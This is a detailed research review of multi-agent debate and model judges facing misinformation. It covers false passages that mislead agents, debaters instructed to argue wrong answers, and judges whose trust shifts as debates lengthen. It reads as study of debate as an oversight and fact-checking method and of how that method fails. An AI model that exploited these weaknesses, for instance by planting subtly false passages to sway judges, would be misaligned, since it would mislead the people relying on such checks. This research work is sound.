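The MINT collection is built from 1,142 existing questions that require the model to fill a blank in an everyday sentence, judge whether an action is ethical, or combine several facts. For each question, Llama 3.3 wrote a false statement that pointed to a wrong answer, then rewrote it in eight styles, such as rumour, hoax and propaganda. This produced 10,278 passages. A relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and the task. Irrelevant passages and empty filler usually lowered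 accuracy by no more than 6 points, and the style of the false passage made little difference.

In the main experiment, three agents debated for up to five rounds, and zero to three of them had read the same false passage. Each debate ended either with a vote or with the last speaker's answer becoming the group's answer, a rule that Becker and colleagues call consensus.

The baseline was a majority vote over three independent answers from the same model, with the passage given to the same number of agents as in the debate. Without this baseline, a debate with one misinformed agent might look robust only because the other two could have outvoted it without any discussion.

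| Agents who read the false passage | Debate compared with the vote |
|---|---|
| None | No clear difference in 16 of 18 comparisons |
| One | Never clearly better; 7 to 12 points worse on ethical questions when the debate ended in a vote |
| Two or three | Up to 24 points better when the debate ended in a vote, and up to 29 when the last speaker decided |

GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B gained on all three tasks when a majority of agents were misinformed. Llama 3.3 gained on ethical questions, and on factual ones when all three agents were misinformed, but it scored about 7 points below the vote on the fill-in-the-blank sentences.

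Both methods had equal exposure to the passage, but debate used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question and the vote only 900 to 4,800. When the two tied, debate had used roughly ten times as many tokens for the same result. Where debate won, more votes would probably not have closed the gap. If misled agents are right only 40% of the time, a majority of three independent answers is right 35% of the time and a majority of nine 27%, because voting amplifies whichever answer is more common. The case with a misinformed majority is therefore the experiment's best evidence that discussion itself can help, although letting one agent reason for longer might have helped too.

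The agents probably have something to discuss because the passage doesn't always convince them. In debates with one misinformed agent, that agent opened with the intended wrong answer in only 30% to 64% of cases. If some misinformed agents still answer from prior knowledge, their disagreement may prompt the others to reconsider. But the recovery was far from complete, as debates in which all three agents had read the passage still ended 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had not seen it. The Suez Canal example resembles this condition, except that one debater has instructions to attack the passage.

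Becker and colleagues also found that agents that had not read the passage were no more likely to adopt the misinformed agent's answer than that of any other agent that disagreed with them. The misinformed agent had more influence mainly because it disagreed more often. The group adopted the misinformed agent's answer more often when that agent spoke last (24% to 62% of cases) than when it spoke first (at most 17%).

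These figures are for unusually effective misinformation. Two other models checked the passages, and the debates used only those the checkers confirmed as misleading, which left 98 to 183 questions per task. The excluded passages did much less damage.

### A one-sentence warning

Becker and colleagues then added one sentence to every agent's instructions, warning that "any extra information provided to participants may be unreliable or incorrect" and telling the agents to check such information against their own knowledge and the task.

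When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning clearly raised accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. The gain was up to 18 points when the debate ended in a vote and up to 28 when the last speaker decided. When only one agent had read the passage, the warning raised accuracy by 6 to 10 points in some combinations, mostly those where the other two agents were not already outvoting the misinformed one.

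A warning could also make agents distrust true passages, so the experimenters tested it with true passages and with no passages. With a vote at the end, accuracy changed by between −6 and +3 points, and none of the changes was statistically clear. This is reassuring, but the experiment had too few questions per task to rule out a small increase in false alarms. The warning is still an attractive first measure because it requires no extra model calls.

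The experimenters also tested a more elaborate safeguard, a verifier model that listed unsupported claims just before the vote, but it did worse. It changed between 2% and 25% of final answers but never improved accuracy, and it lowered accuracy on ethical questions by 7 or 8 points for two of the three models. The agents had already settled on their solutions by the time they received its report.

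### What discussion can add

A majority vote discards the right answer whenever only a minority holds it. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), three agents split two to one on 686 of 1,754 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of them, about one in four. A perfect judge could have added 10 percentage points to the vote's accuracy. But the dissenter was wrong in the other 511 cases, so a judge that can't tell a correct dissent from a wrong one should stay with the majority.

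Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, turn this into an equation for debate's gain over a vote:

gain = H × R + N × I − V × L

Suppose that a vote among the agents is right on 75% of questions. On another 10%, the vote is wrong although some agent has the right answer, and on the remaining 15%, no agent starts with the right answer. If debate recovers the right answer on 40% of the questions where some agent had it but the vote was wrong, it gains 4 percentage points. Solving 2% of the questions that no agent got right at first adds another 0.3. But if debate also turns 6% of the vote's right answers into wrong ones, it loses 4.5 points and ends up 0.2 points worse than the vote. When the vote is usually right, even a low rate of spoiled answers can cancel the benefit of debate.

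In their experiments, four agents running on Qwen3-4B averaged 74.79% with ordinary consensus debate, compared with 71.58% for a vote over 20 independent answers. With OLMo-3-7B, the scores were 60.12% and 58.24%. Debate's advantage with Qwen depends heavily on one set of 60 moral questions, where accuracy rose from 30% to 50%. Without that set, the averages are 78.3% and 77.5%, so these figures alone are not very strong evidence for ordinary debate.

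Two further tests provide better evidence that the discussion matters. In the first, Zhao and colleagues applied the same final step, a vote followed by a judge, to the agents' answers before the discussion and after each round. Accuracy rose from 76.45% before the discussion to 78.52% after three rounds, so the discussion added about two points to what the final step achieved without it.

The second test addresses the weak point in the urn explanation, which is the assumption that models only count answers. Zhao and colleagues took correct and incorrect arguments of the same length and removed every mention of the answer they supported. If the assumption were right, both kinds of argument should have had the same effect, but the correct ones left the models more favourable to the right answer in all four combinations of model and dataset. However, the arguments came from agents that were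 trying to be right, and a debater told to defend a falsehood might write a better wrong argument.

Mixing different models can produce larger gains, but these come from adding a stronger model. In *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) added a different model to two copies of Qwen-7B, which scored 58.7% alone on hard maths problems. After one exchange, a peer that scored 67.8% raised the Qwen agents' accuracy by 7.9 points more than discussion among Qwen agents did, and a peer that scored 80.2% raised it by 16.9 points more. In three other pairings where the added model was weaker, the average gain was only half a point. In the five settings where they could make the full comparison, the panel's majority never beat the best accuracy of its influential member. A fair test of a mixed debate therefore compares it with both a vote and the strongest model on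 its own.

The same influence is dangerous when the strong model argues for a wrong answer. When the 80.2% peer was told to do so, the Qwen agents' final accuracy was 27.6 points lower than with the honest version. Judged debate always assigns one side to argue for a wrong answer, so it relies on the opponent and the judge to limit the damage.

Agreement at the end of a debate is also weaker evidence of a correct answer than it looks. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) reports that debate consistently increased the number of questions on which all three agents agreed on a wrong answer. After 12 rounds, the three agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when each agent reconsidered its answer alone for the same number of rounds.

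Visible disagreement can be equally misleading. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had models debate opinion questions with friendly, neutral or hostile instructions. Fewer than 20% of replies reported strong agreement under hostile instructions, compared with more than 70% under friendly ones. Yet the models ended with the option they had started with in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. The questions had no right answer, so the result doesn't measure accuracy, but it shows that disagreement in a transcript doesn't prove the agents reconsidered their answers.

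### Do judges correct themselves?

The two sides in a judged debate would always tie in a vote, so the right baseline is the judge deciding alone with the same evidence, several times if needed to match the debate's computation. Experiments more often compare debate with consultancy, in which only one model argues its side to the judge.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such experiment on misinformation. The researchers selected 121 claims about COVID-19 that scientific articles could settle, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical ones. They recruited 68 judges from 650 candidates, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones. Each judge gave a verdict and a confidence rating, spent three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant,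 which could cite reference sources, and then gave a second verdict. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate's advantage over consultancy was about 10 points overall. It was 15 points for judges with mainstream views, mainly because consultancy made their judgements worse. For the sceptics it was just under 5 points, which could be due to chance, as could the difference between the two groups (p = .13).

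When a single consultant argued for a false verdict to a judge who had started with the right one, the judge gave up the right verdict about half the time. Judges with mainstream views switched from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancy sessions but only 8.6% of debates. Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after debate.

This is good evidence that people who consult one possibly mistaken chatbot would benefit from hearing the other side. But two debaters also supply more arguments than one consultant, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from the opposition and how much from the extra material. The experiment also didn't include judges who just read the sources themselves.

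Rahman and colleagues then replaced the human judges with language models. After debate, GPT-4o reached 69.8% accuracy and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B reached 70.7%, both close to the human result. When the experimenters gave GPT-4o personas based on the human judges, including their age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19, its accuracy rose to 77.3%, or 78.5% if the debaters also knew the persona. All the model judges did better after debate than after consultancy, but that comparison doesn't measure how accurate they would have been with no advice.

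Carro and colleagues did measure model judges before and after debate, and found that it corrected them much less reliably than it corrected people. As described earlier, GPT-5.2 gained accuracy and Claude Sonnet 4 may have lost some. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o showed no clear change. Three small models all lost accuracy, but the loss was statistically clear only for Gemma-3-4B, which fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Some of the larger models started above 90% and had little room to improve, but that can't explain Gemma's drop.

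Assigning beliefs to the judges gave equally mixed results. When instructed to hold a false general belief about the topic, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Rahman and colleagues found that personas helped GPT-4o, but this benefit may therefore not carry over to other models or other ways of assigning beliefs.

Combining debate with voting worked well for human judges. Carro and colleagues grouped the verdicts that judges gave separately after reading a debate, and a majority vote raised the groups' accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. Weighting the votes by confidence raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%. In a related experiment, letting the judges discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

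For model judges, discussion helped only when the panel was diverse. Panels of seven different judges improved from 58.3% to 64.3% by deliberating, while panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that could be due to chance. In the uniform panels, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a right answer (16.5%) than a wrong one (8.6%). In the diverse panels, minority judges abandoned right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8%. Designers who want several model judges would do better to use different models and count their votes than to have identical ones talk until they agree.

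### Unreadable verdicts that look like persuasion

Some apparent effects of debate may come from the software that records the verdicts. Yang and colleagues report an example from their own experiment. Pairs of judge models had to decide which of two responses, A or B, was better, and then debated for up to three rounds. When Qwen3-1.7B debated the much stronger GLM-5.1, measured accuracy rose by 31.7 points between the first verdict and the last.

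The software extracted each verdict from the model's written reply. If it couldn't read a verdict, it recorded A in the first round and kept the previous verdict in later rounds. It didn't save the original replies or note which verdicts it couldn't read, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from debate.

A hypothetical example shows how the error arises. A judge model compares 100 pairs of responses, with A the right answer in half of them, and prefers the right response in 80. In the first round, 40 of its replies are in the wrong format, and the software records each as A. About 20 of those are correct by chance, and 48 of the 60 readable replies are correct, so the model scores 68%. After the debate, all its replies are in the correct format and it scores 80%. The debate appears to have added 12 points, even though the model prefers the same response in every pair as it did before.

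When software can't read a judge's verdict in a misinformation test, a default of "true" would count a false passage as a miss, and a default of "false" would count a true passage as a false alarm. If longer transcripts make formatting failures more common, a default of "true" could raise the miss rate as debates lengthen, even if the judge is no more credulous. Yang and colleagues recommend saving every raw reply and intermediate verdict, recording whether the software could read each one, and stating the default rule. Their results also show why debate should be compared with the stronger model alone. Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 reached 89.7% after debate, while GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% by itself.

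Similar faults can make debate look worse than it is. Ferreira and colleagues found that long transcripts had overflowed, without any warning, some models' context windows (the maximum amount of text they can process at once). Debate appeared to trail the vote by 1.8 points before the correction and was level with it afterwards.

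## What happens to subtle and blatant errors as a debate gets longer?

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Trust Context*, gave a judge passages containing errors of known size and recorded its answer after one, three and five rounds of debate. When a date in the passage was wrong by 20 years, all five models tested were less accurate after five rounds than after one, by 13 to 43 percentage points. When the date was wrong by 100 or 200 years, accuracy never fell by more than 10 points, and in three cases it rose slightly.

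### Passages with errors of a known size

The altered passages come from *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), a collection of 1,294 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, recent news, and dates, names and places from Wikipedia. Each question comes with a passage that contains the answer and up to ten altered versions that give a wrong one. For doses, records and news, the researchers multiplied the true figure by factors from 0.1 to 10. They moved years in steps of 20, up to 100 years earlier or later. For names, a language model wrote three increasingly silly replacements, such as Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle and Blob Lawnface for Bob Green.

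The collection includes the correct passages as well. Without them, a model could do well just by ignoring every document it read.

One question asks for the year of the census that counted 35 people in Lukhi, a village in north-eastern Iran. The answer is 2006. Zhou and colleagues give two altered versions as examples, one with 1966, which they call a moderate change, and one with 2106, which they call blatant. (Elsewhere in the paper, an offset of 40 counts as mild and 60 as moderate.)

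Iran held national censuses in 1966 and 1986, so a reader who knows nothing about Lukhi has no reason to doubt either date, while anyone can reject 2106. But an offset of 20 can also give 2026, which was still in the future when the experimenters ran the test. Two passages with the same offset can therefore differ a lot in plausibility, so offset is only a rough measure of how hard an error is to notice.

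Wu and colleagues tested six models on single questions, without debate. When GPT-4o could answer a question correctly on its own but was given a passage with a wrong answer, it followed the passage 60.8% of the time. Claude Opus, the most resistant of the six, did so 31.3% of the time. The models adopted a false value less often the further it was from the truth.

For example, Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a committee of the US House of Representatives in 1976. Without a passage, GPT-4o answered 1975. When the passage gave the year as 1965, GPT-4o answered 1965, but when the passage gave it as 1899 or 2053, GPT-4o answered 1975 again.

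How readily a model accepts a false passage also depends partly on the wording of its instructions. In a separate comparison, GPT-4 followed the passage more when told to rely only on it than when told to use reasonable judgement based on what it knew.

These models are now old, but newer ones also tend to let small errors through. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 86 questions in health, psychology and economics. The researchers kept only questions that every model could answer correctly at least 80% of the time without help. A language model then wrote documents supporting a wrong answer, and the researchers asked the five models to use these documents in realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet. The models pointed out the conflict between the document and the correct answer almost every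 time when the document was implausible, but only about a quarter of the time when it was highly plausible. The plausibility ratings came from the same five models, so they may not match what a human expert would find convincing.

Small numerical errors are also harder to catch when the evidence is right and the claim is wrong. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) tests whether models can catch an altered number in a claim by checking it against correct evidence. Qwen3-8B, a small model without special training for the task, was right 88.0% of the time when the altered number was within 10% of the original and 96.7% when it was off by more than 100%. This gap is much smaller than the ones in the debate experiment, probably because the model can compare two numbers on the page instead of relying on memory. These percentage ranges don't carry over to dates,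 because moving 2006 by 20 years changes the number by only 1%.

### Four levels of knowing a fact

How easily a passage misleads a model also depends on how well the model knows the fact. To measure this, Zhou and colleagues adapted a scale from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024), which separates facts a model already knows from facts that are new to it. Gekhman and colleagues asked each question with ten different prompts and, for each prompt, recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 more answers generated with some randomness. Zhou and colleagues simplified this by generating 32 answers with some randomness and counting how many were right. The model saw no passage in either version.

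| Level | Original definition | Simplified version, right answers out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most likely answer is right with every prompt | 28 or more |
| Maybe known | The most likely answer is right with some prompts | 10 to 27 |
| Weakly known | The most likely answer is never right, but a random one sometimes is | 1 to 9 |
| Unknown | No answer is ever right | 0 |

In one of the paper's illustrations, a model names St. Louis as the host of the 1904 Olympics in 28 of 32 answers, so the fact counts as highly known. If the model names the winner of baseball's 1974 World Series in only six, that fact counts as weakly known.

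The scale measures how often the model gives the right answer, which isn't always the same as knowing it. A model that has never come across Lukhi but knows the years of the Iranian censuses would say 2006 some of the time, so the fact would count as weakly known or better.

Zhou and colleagues then gave the model the altered passages, still without debate, and counted how often it repeated the false answer. For highly known facts, it did so less often as the offset grew. For weakly known and unknown facts, it repeated the false answer more than 70% of the time, even at the largest offsets. This is reasonable when the false date is plausible, because a model that doesn't know when the census took place has no other source, but it is less reasonable when the date is off by a century or two.

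The debate results are not broken down by how well the model knows each fact. Such a breakdown would have helped show whether extra rounds mainly cause errors on facts the model barely knows, or can also lead it to abandon answers it would otherwise give reliably.

### The debate procedure

The debate test has 600 items, half with correct passages and half with altered ones. The published percentages are consistent with 60 altered passages at each of five offsets (20, 40, 60, 100 and 200 years). ClashEval itself changes years by at most 100, so the 200-year offset is an addition.

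For each item, the model first answers the question twice, once with the passage and once from prior knowledge. The first debater defends the passage-based answer, and the second defends the answer from prior knowledge. They take turns arguing and challenging each other. After one, three or five rounds, the judge reads the question, the passage and the whole transcript, then picks the winning answer and briefly explains why.

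The same model plays both debaters and the judge. Each contribution is limited to 300 tokens, and the experimenters set the randomness to zero. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Llama 3.3 70B, models dating from January 2024 to February 2025.

In the Lukhi example with 1966, one debater would argue for 1966 and the other for whatever year the model gives from memory. If that year is also wrong, such as 1996, the judge has no right answer to choose. If the passage and the model's memory both give the correct year, 2006, the debaters have nothing to argue about.

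An answer counts as correct only if it matches the true one exactly, so a judge can reject the false date in an altered passage and still be marked wrong. In the Frank Thompson example, GPT-4o's answer of 1975 would count as wrong, although the model had rightly ignored a passage that said 2053. Accuracy on altered passages is therefore lower than the share of false dates the judge rejects.

Zhou and colleagues calculated what each model would score on the altered passages if it ignored them and answered from memory. GPT-4o would score 50.00%, Claude Sonnet 3.7 47.67% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 31.67%. These figures are a more sensible baseline than 100% for a judge given an altered passage. The paper reports identical figures for Claude Haiku 3.5 and Llama 3.3 at all five offsets, which is unlikely for two unrelated models, so one set may be a copying error.

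### Subtle errors get through, blatant ones less so

The table shows accuracy in per cent on altered passages, after one round and after five.

| Model | Offset 20, one round | Offset 20, five rounds | Offset 200, one round | Offset 200, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25.00 | 10.00 | 26.67 | 25.00 |
| GPT-4o | 56.67 | 33.33 | 60.00 | 55.00 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28.33 | 15.00 | 33.33 | 31.67 |
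| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 46.67 | 3.33 | 56.67 | 46.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.00 | 15.00 | 41.67 | 33.33 |

Claude Sonnet 3.7's accuracy fell the most. It gave the right year for 28 of the 60 passages with a subtle error after one round of debate, but for only two after five rounds. Answering from memory, it would have been right on half of the passages. GPT-4o's accuracy fell the least, from 34 right answers to 20.

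With only 60 passages in each group, some of the smaller changes could be due to chance. Claude Haiku 3.5's drop from 17 right answers to 9 is not very convincing by itself. The evidence is stronger because all five models moved in the same direction, but they all read the same passages, so an unusual set would have affected them all.

The offsets in between show that the damage shrinks gradually as the error grows. The next table averages the five models.

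| Offset | One round | Three rounds | Five rounds | Change from one to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38.3 | 17.3 | 15.3 | −23.0 |
| 40 | 37.0 | 22.7 | 19.0 | −18.0 |
| 60 | 40.3 | 30.7 | 28.7 | −11.7 |
| 100 | 34.3 | 31.3 | 32.3 | −2.0 |
| 200 | 43.7 | 37.7 | 38.3 | −5.3 |

Most of the decline happens between the first and third rounds. After that, the averages barely change, and GPT-3.5 Turbo recovers slightly at offset 20, from 5% to 10%. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 keeps getting worse on subtle errors, falling from 15% after three rounds to 3.33% after five.

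After one round, the size of the error makes little difference to the judges' accuracy. They do worst at offset 100, although its larger errors should be easier to detect than those at offset 20. This may be because the questions differ between offsets. GPT-3.5 Turbo could answer 41.67% of the questions at offset 200 from memory, but only 21.67% of those at offset 100. After five rounds, accuracy rises steadily with the offset, from 15.3% to 38.3%.

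### The gain on correct passages

Longer debates made the judges much more accurate on correct passages. The last column shows the same models' results with few-shot prompting, in which they saw four worked examples and then answered without debate.

| Model | One round | Three rounds | Five rounds | No debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.67 | 83.30 | 90.33 | 99.30 |
| GPT-4o | 70.00 | 96.00 | 96.00 | 99.33 |
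| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 55.67 | 94.67 | 97.00 | 99.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 61.67 | 98.67 | 99.33 | 98.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.67 | 92.33 | 93.33 | 98.67 |

After one round, GPT-4o got 90 of the 300 questions wrong even though the passage contained the right answer. After five rounds, it got only 12 wrong. A short debate therefore protects against false passages but raises many false alarms. GPT-3.5 Turbo was wrong on almost two thirds of the correct passages after one round, so it would be close to useless as a fact-checker at that length.

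Going from one round to five raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 26 points on correct passages and lowered it by 12 on altered ones. The longer debate therefore gives more right answers overall unless more than about two thirds of the passages are altered, or just over half if every altered passage contains a subtle error. Most document collections contain far fewer false passages than that, so a designer who looked only at overall accuracy would choose the longer debate and might not notice that it catches fewer subtle errors.

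### How the same models did without debate

The few-shot model answered almost every question correctly when the passage was correct. It was much less accurate on altered passages, as was debate after five rounds. The table gives accuracy in per cent over all five offsets.

| Model | No debate | One round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.00 | 23.99 | 17.00 |
| GPT-4o | 42.27 | 57.33 | 45.33 |
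| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 16.33 | 26.33 | 21.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 43.04 | 50.33 | 24.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.67 | 35.66 | 25.67 |

Four of the models still did somewhat better on altered passages after a five-round debate than with no debate. Llama gained the most, 16 points, but lost about 5 on correct passages. GPT-4o gained 3 points on altered passages and lost 3 on correct ones, a poor result for ten debate speeches and a judgement. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did much worse with the debate, losing 18 points on altered passages and gaining less than one on correct ones.

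Averaged over the five models, the few-shot method scored 13.0% at offset 20 and 36.0% at offset 200, compared with 15.3% and 38.3% for five rounds of debate. The longer debates therefore brought the judges' average scores back to roughly what they were without debate.

A capable model can get worse at this task even without a debate opponent to mislead it. In another comparison, the model answered the question, listed problems with its answer and then revised it. This lowered accuracy on altered passages from about 42% to 22% for GPT-4o and from about 43% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, although the three weaker models improved.

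Zhou and colleagues also ran a consensus debate of up to five rounds among three copies of the same model, all of which had read the passage. Average accuracy at offset 20 was 17.3%, hardly better than judged debate after five rounds. At offset 200 it was 53.0%, about 15 points better than judged debate. With a correct passage, the consensus debates were right at least 97% of the time for every model. When the false date is absurd, three models that are free to agree on another answer seem to do better than a judge choosing between two prepared cases.

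The advantage at large offsets may be partly an artifact of how the experimenters altered the dates. An offset of 100 or 200 leaves the last two digits of the year unchanged. A model given 2106 can treat it as a typing error and guess 2006 without knowing anything about Lukhi, whereas 1986 gives no such clue. Consistent with this, at offset 200 GPT-4o would have been right 50.00% of the time from memory, but it scored 61.67% when it read the false passage without debate and 71.67% in the consensus debate. Other details in the passage may also have helped it recall the date, but some of the accuracy on blatant errors probably comes from repairing the date rather than from knowing the fact.

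This could also affect the judged debates, because the first debater defends the answer the model gives after reading the passage. If the model has already changed 2106 to 2006, that debater may argue for the true answer, and extra rounds can do little harm. A test with offsets of 90 and 190 would avoid the problem.

### How Zhou and colleagues interpret the results

Zhou and colleagues conclude that "short debates reinforce prior bias, while longer debates risk accepting false context". They think that after one round, the judge tends to side with the model's prior belief, which protects it from false passages but makes it reject many correct ones. As the debate continues, the judge gives more weight to the passage, whether the passage is right or wrong. They suggest that detection of subtle errors suffers most because the judge tries to reconcile the competing claims, and small inconsistencies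 are easier to overlook. The accuracy figures fit this account, but they can't show whether the judge has stopped noticing subtle errors or has become more willing to trust any passage. They propose hiding the passage from one of the debaters and taking into account how confident the model is in its own answer.

The paper's text sometimes simplifies the results in its tables. It says accuracy on correct passages reaches nearly 100% by the third round, which is true of Claude Sonnet 3.7 but not of GPT-3.5 Turbo (83.30%) or Llama 3.3 (92.33%). It also says GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Llama 3.3 lose the most accuracy on subtle errors, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude Haiku 3.5 lose 15 and 13 points on them, and neither loses more than 2 points at offset 200.

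The paper also calls blatant errors "consistently detectable". Accuracy on them is fairly stable but not high. After five rounds, GPT-4o gave the right answer for 48.33% of passages at offset 100 and 55.00% at offset 200, and no other model reached 50% at either offset. Some wrong answers will have come from judges that rejected the passage but didn't know the true date. Even so, a reader who relied on the judge for the year of the Lukhi census would get a wrong answer about half the time from GPT-4o and more than half the time from the other four models, even when the passage was wrong by a century or more.

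## Does the judge stop seeing subtle errors, or stop distrusting every passage?

GPT-4o gave the right year for 34 of the 60 passages with a subtle error after one round of debate, but for only 20 after five rounds. The judge may have detected these errors at first, and the longer debate then persuaded it to accept the wrong dates. Or it may have rejected almost every passage after one round, including many with true dates, without detecting the errors, and the longer debate made it accept more passages of both kinds.

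The answer affects how to improve a detector. If the judge accepts passages too readily, a stricter rule for accepting them may be enough, but a judge that overlooks errors needs better evidence or a stronger model.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used for decades to study uncertain decisions, separates these two faults. Imagine that the judge gives every passage a suspicion score and rejects those above a threshold. False passages tend to score higher than true ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the groups' averages, measured in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the groups. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

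d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of false passages the judge rejects, and F is the share of true passages it rejects. z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A positive c means the judge tends to accept passages, and a negative c means it tends to reject them.

Suppose one judge rejects 84% of false passages and 50% of true ones, while another rejects 50% of false passages and 16% of true ones. Both have a d′ of 1, so they are equally good at telling true from false. But their criterion, c, differs: it is −0.5 for the suspicious judge and 0.5 for the trusting one. Someone who tested them only on false passages would wrongly conclude that the suspicious judge was the better detector. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) makes the same point about language models, which can discriminate equally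 well but have very different criteria.

Extra text can shift a model's criterion with little change in its sensitivity. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models review restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements. They varied how thoroughly the recommending assistant described its own checks. With no description, the reviewers rejected 99% of the bad recommendations and 39% of the good ones. With the most elaborate description, they rejected all of the bad ones and 60% of the good ones. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, although sensitivity (d′) rose slightly, from 2.42 to 2.68.

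Here the longer text made the reviewers more suspicious, the opposite of what happened in the debates. The evidence against each bad recommendation was easy to see, so the experiment can't show how reviewers handle subtle errors. Still, models' criteria seem easy to shift. In *Represented but misread* (2026), changing the order of the answer options shifted the criterion c by 0.78 on average and sensitivity d′ by only 0.16.

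### Mostly general distrust

A judge that was checking whether the date made sense should do much better when the date is wrong by 200 years than when it is wrong by 20. After one round, GPT-4o does barely better on the larger error. The table shows its accuracy in per cent on altered passages.

| Offset | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 56.67 | 53.33 | 58.33 | 58.33 | 60.00 |
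| Five rounds | 33.33 | 41.67 | 48.33 | 48.33 | 55.00 |

After one round, GPT-4o wrongly answered 90 of the 300 questions with correct passages, and this understates its distrust. When the model's memory agrees with a correct passage, both debaters defend the same answer and the judge has no wrong answer to choose. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o could answer 54% of ClashEval's year questions from memory. If that also holds for the questions in the debate test, only about 140 of the 300 correct passages led to a real dispute, and in almost two thirds of those the judge chose a wrong year from memory over the right year in the passage. After five rounds it made only 12 such mistakes, which would be fewer than one in ten disputes.

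A judge that ignored the passages would be right about half the time on both altered and correct ones. GPT-4o scored 57% on altered passages and 70% on correct ones, so it used the passages a little. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 50% on altered passages, where answering from memory would have scored 48%, and 62% on correct ones. The early success on subtle errors therefore came largely from a general distrust of the passages.

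By the fifth round, GPT-4o's accuracy rises with the size of the error, from 33% for the smallest errors to 55% for the largest. The longer debate stops the model from flagging passages as false by default. Its verdict then depends more on whether the date is believable, and a date that is 20 years off usually is.

Signal detection theory makes the comparison more exact. In the next table, a right answer on an altered passage counts as a rejection, and a wrong answer on a correct passage counts as a false alarm.

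| Model and offset | d′, one round | d′, five rounds | c, one round | c, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20 | 0.69 | 1.32 | 0.18 | 1.09 |
| GPT-4o, 200 | 0.78 | 1.88 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, 20 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 2.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, 200 | 0.46 | 2.39 | 0.06 | 1.28 |

In every row, the criterion shifts far towards acceptance and sensitivity doesn't fall. The shift is more than enough to explain the lost accuracy on subtle errors. If d′ had stayed at its one-round value while false alarms fell as they did, GPT-4o's score at offset 20 would have dropped to about 15%, lower than the 33% it actually scored, and Claude Sonnet 3.7's to about 1%, close to its actual 3%.

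The apparent rise in sensitivity to subtle errors is much less certain. Under the exact-match scoring described earlier, the judge must know the true year as well as reject the false one. A judge that rejected every altered passage would still score only about 50%, which makes the one-round values of d′ too low. Claude Sonnet 3.7's five-round values at offset 20 also depend on just two right answers to altered passages and two wrong answers to correct ones.

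Zhou and colleagues also report how often the judge preferred the answer from memory, right or wrong, a measure that avoids the scoring problem. By the end of the debate on subtle errors, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so less than 20% of the time. Their low accuracy therefore comes mainly from siding with the passage, not from rejecting it and then failing to recall the true year.

### Did debate remove a correct doubt?

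Restored trust can't fully explain Claude Sonnet 3.7's results. Without debate, it gave the right year for 16 of the 60 passages with a subtle error, but after five rounds it did so for only two. Yet it trusted correct passages about equally, with four wrong answers out of 300 without debate and two after five rounds. If the long debate had only returned the judge to its usual level of trust, it should have scored about 16. These figures give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.6 without debate and 0.6 after five rounds. The model also scored 15 to 22 points below its no-debate level at each of the other four offsets.

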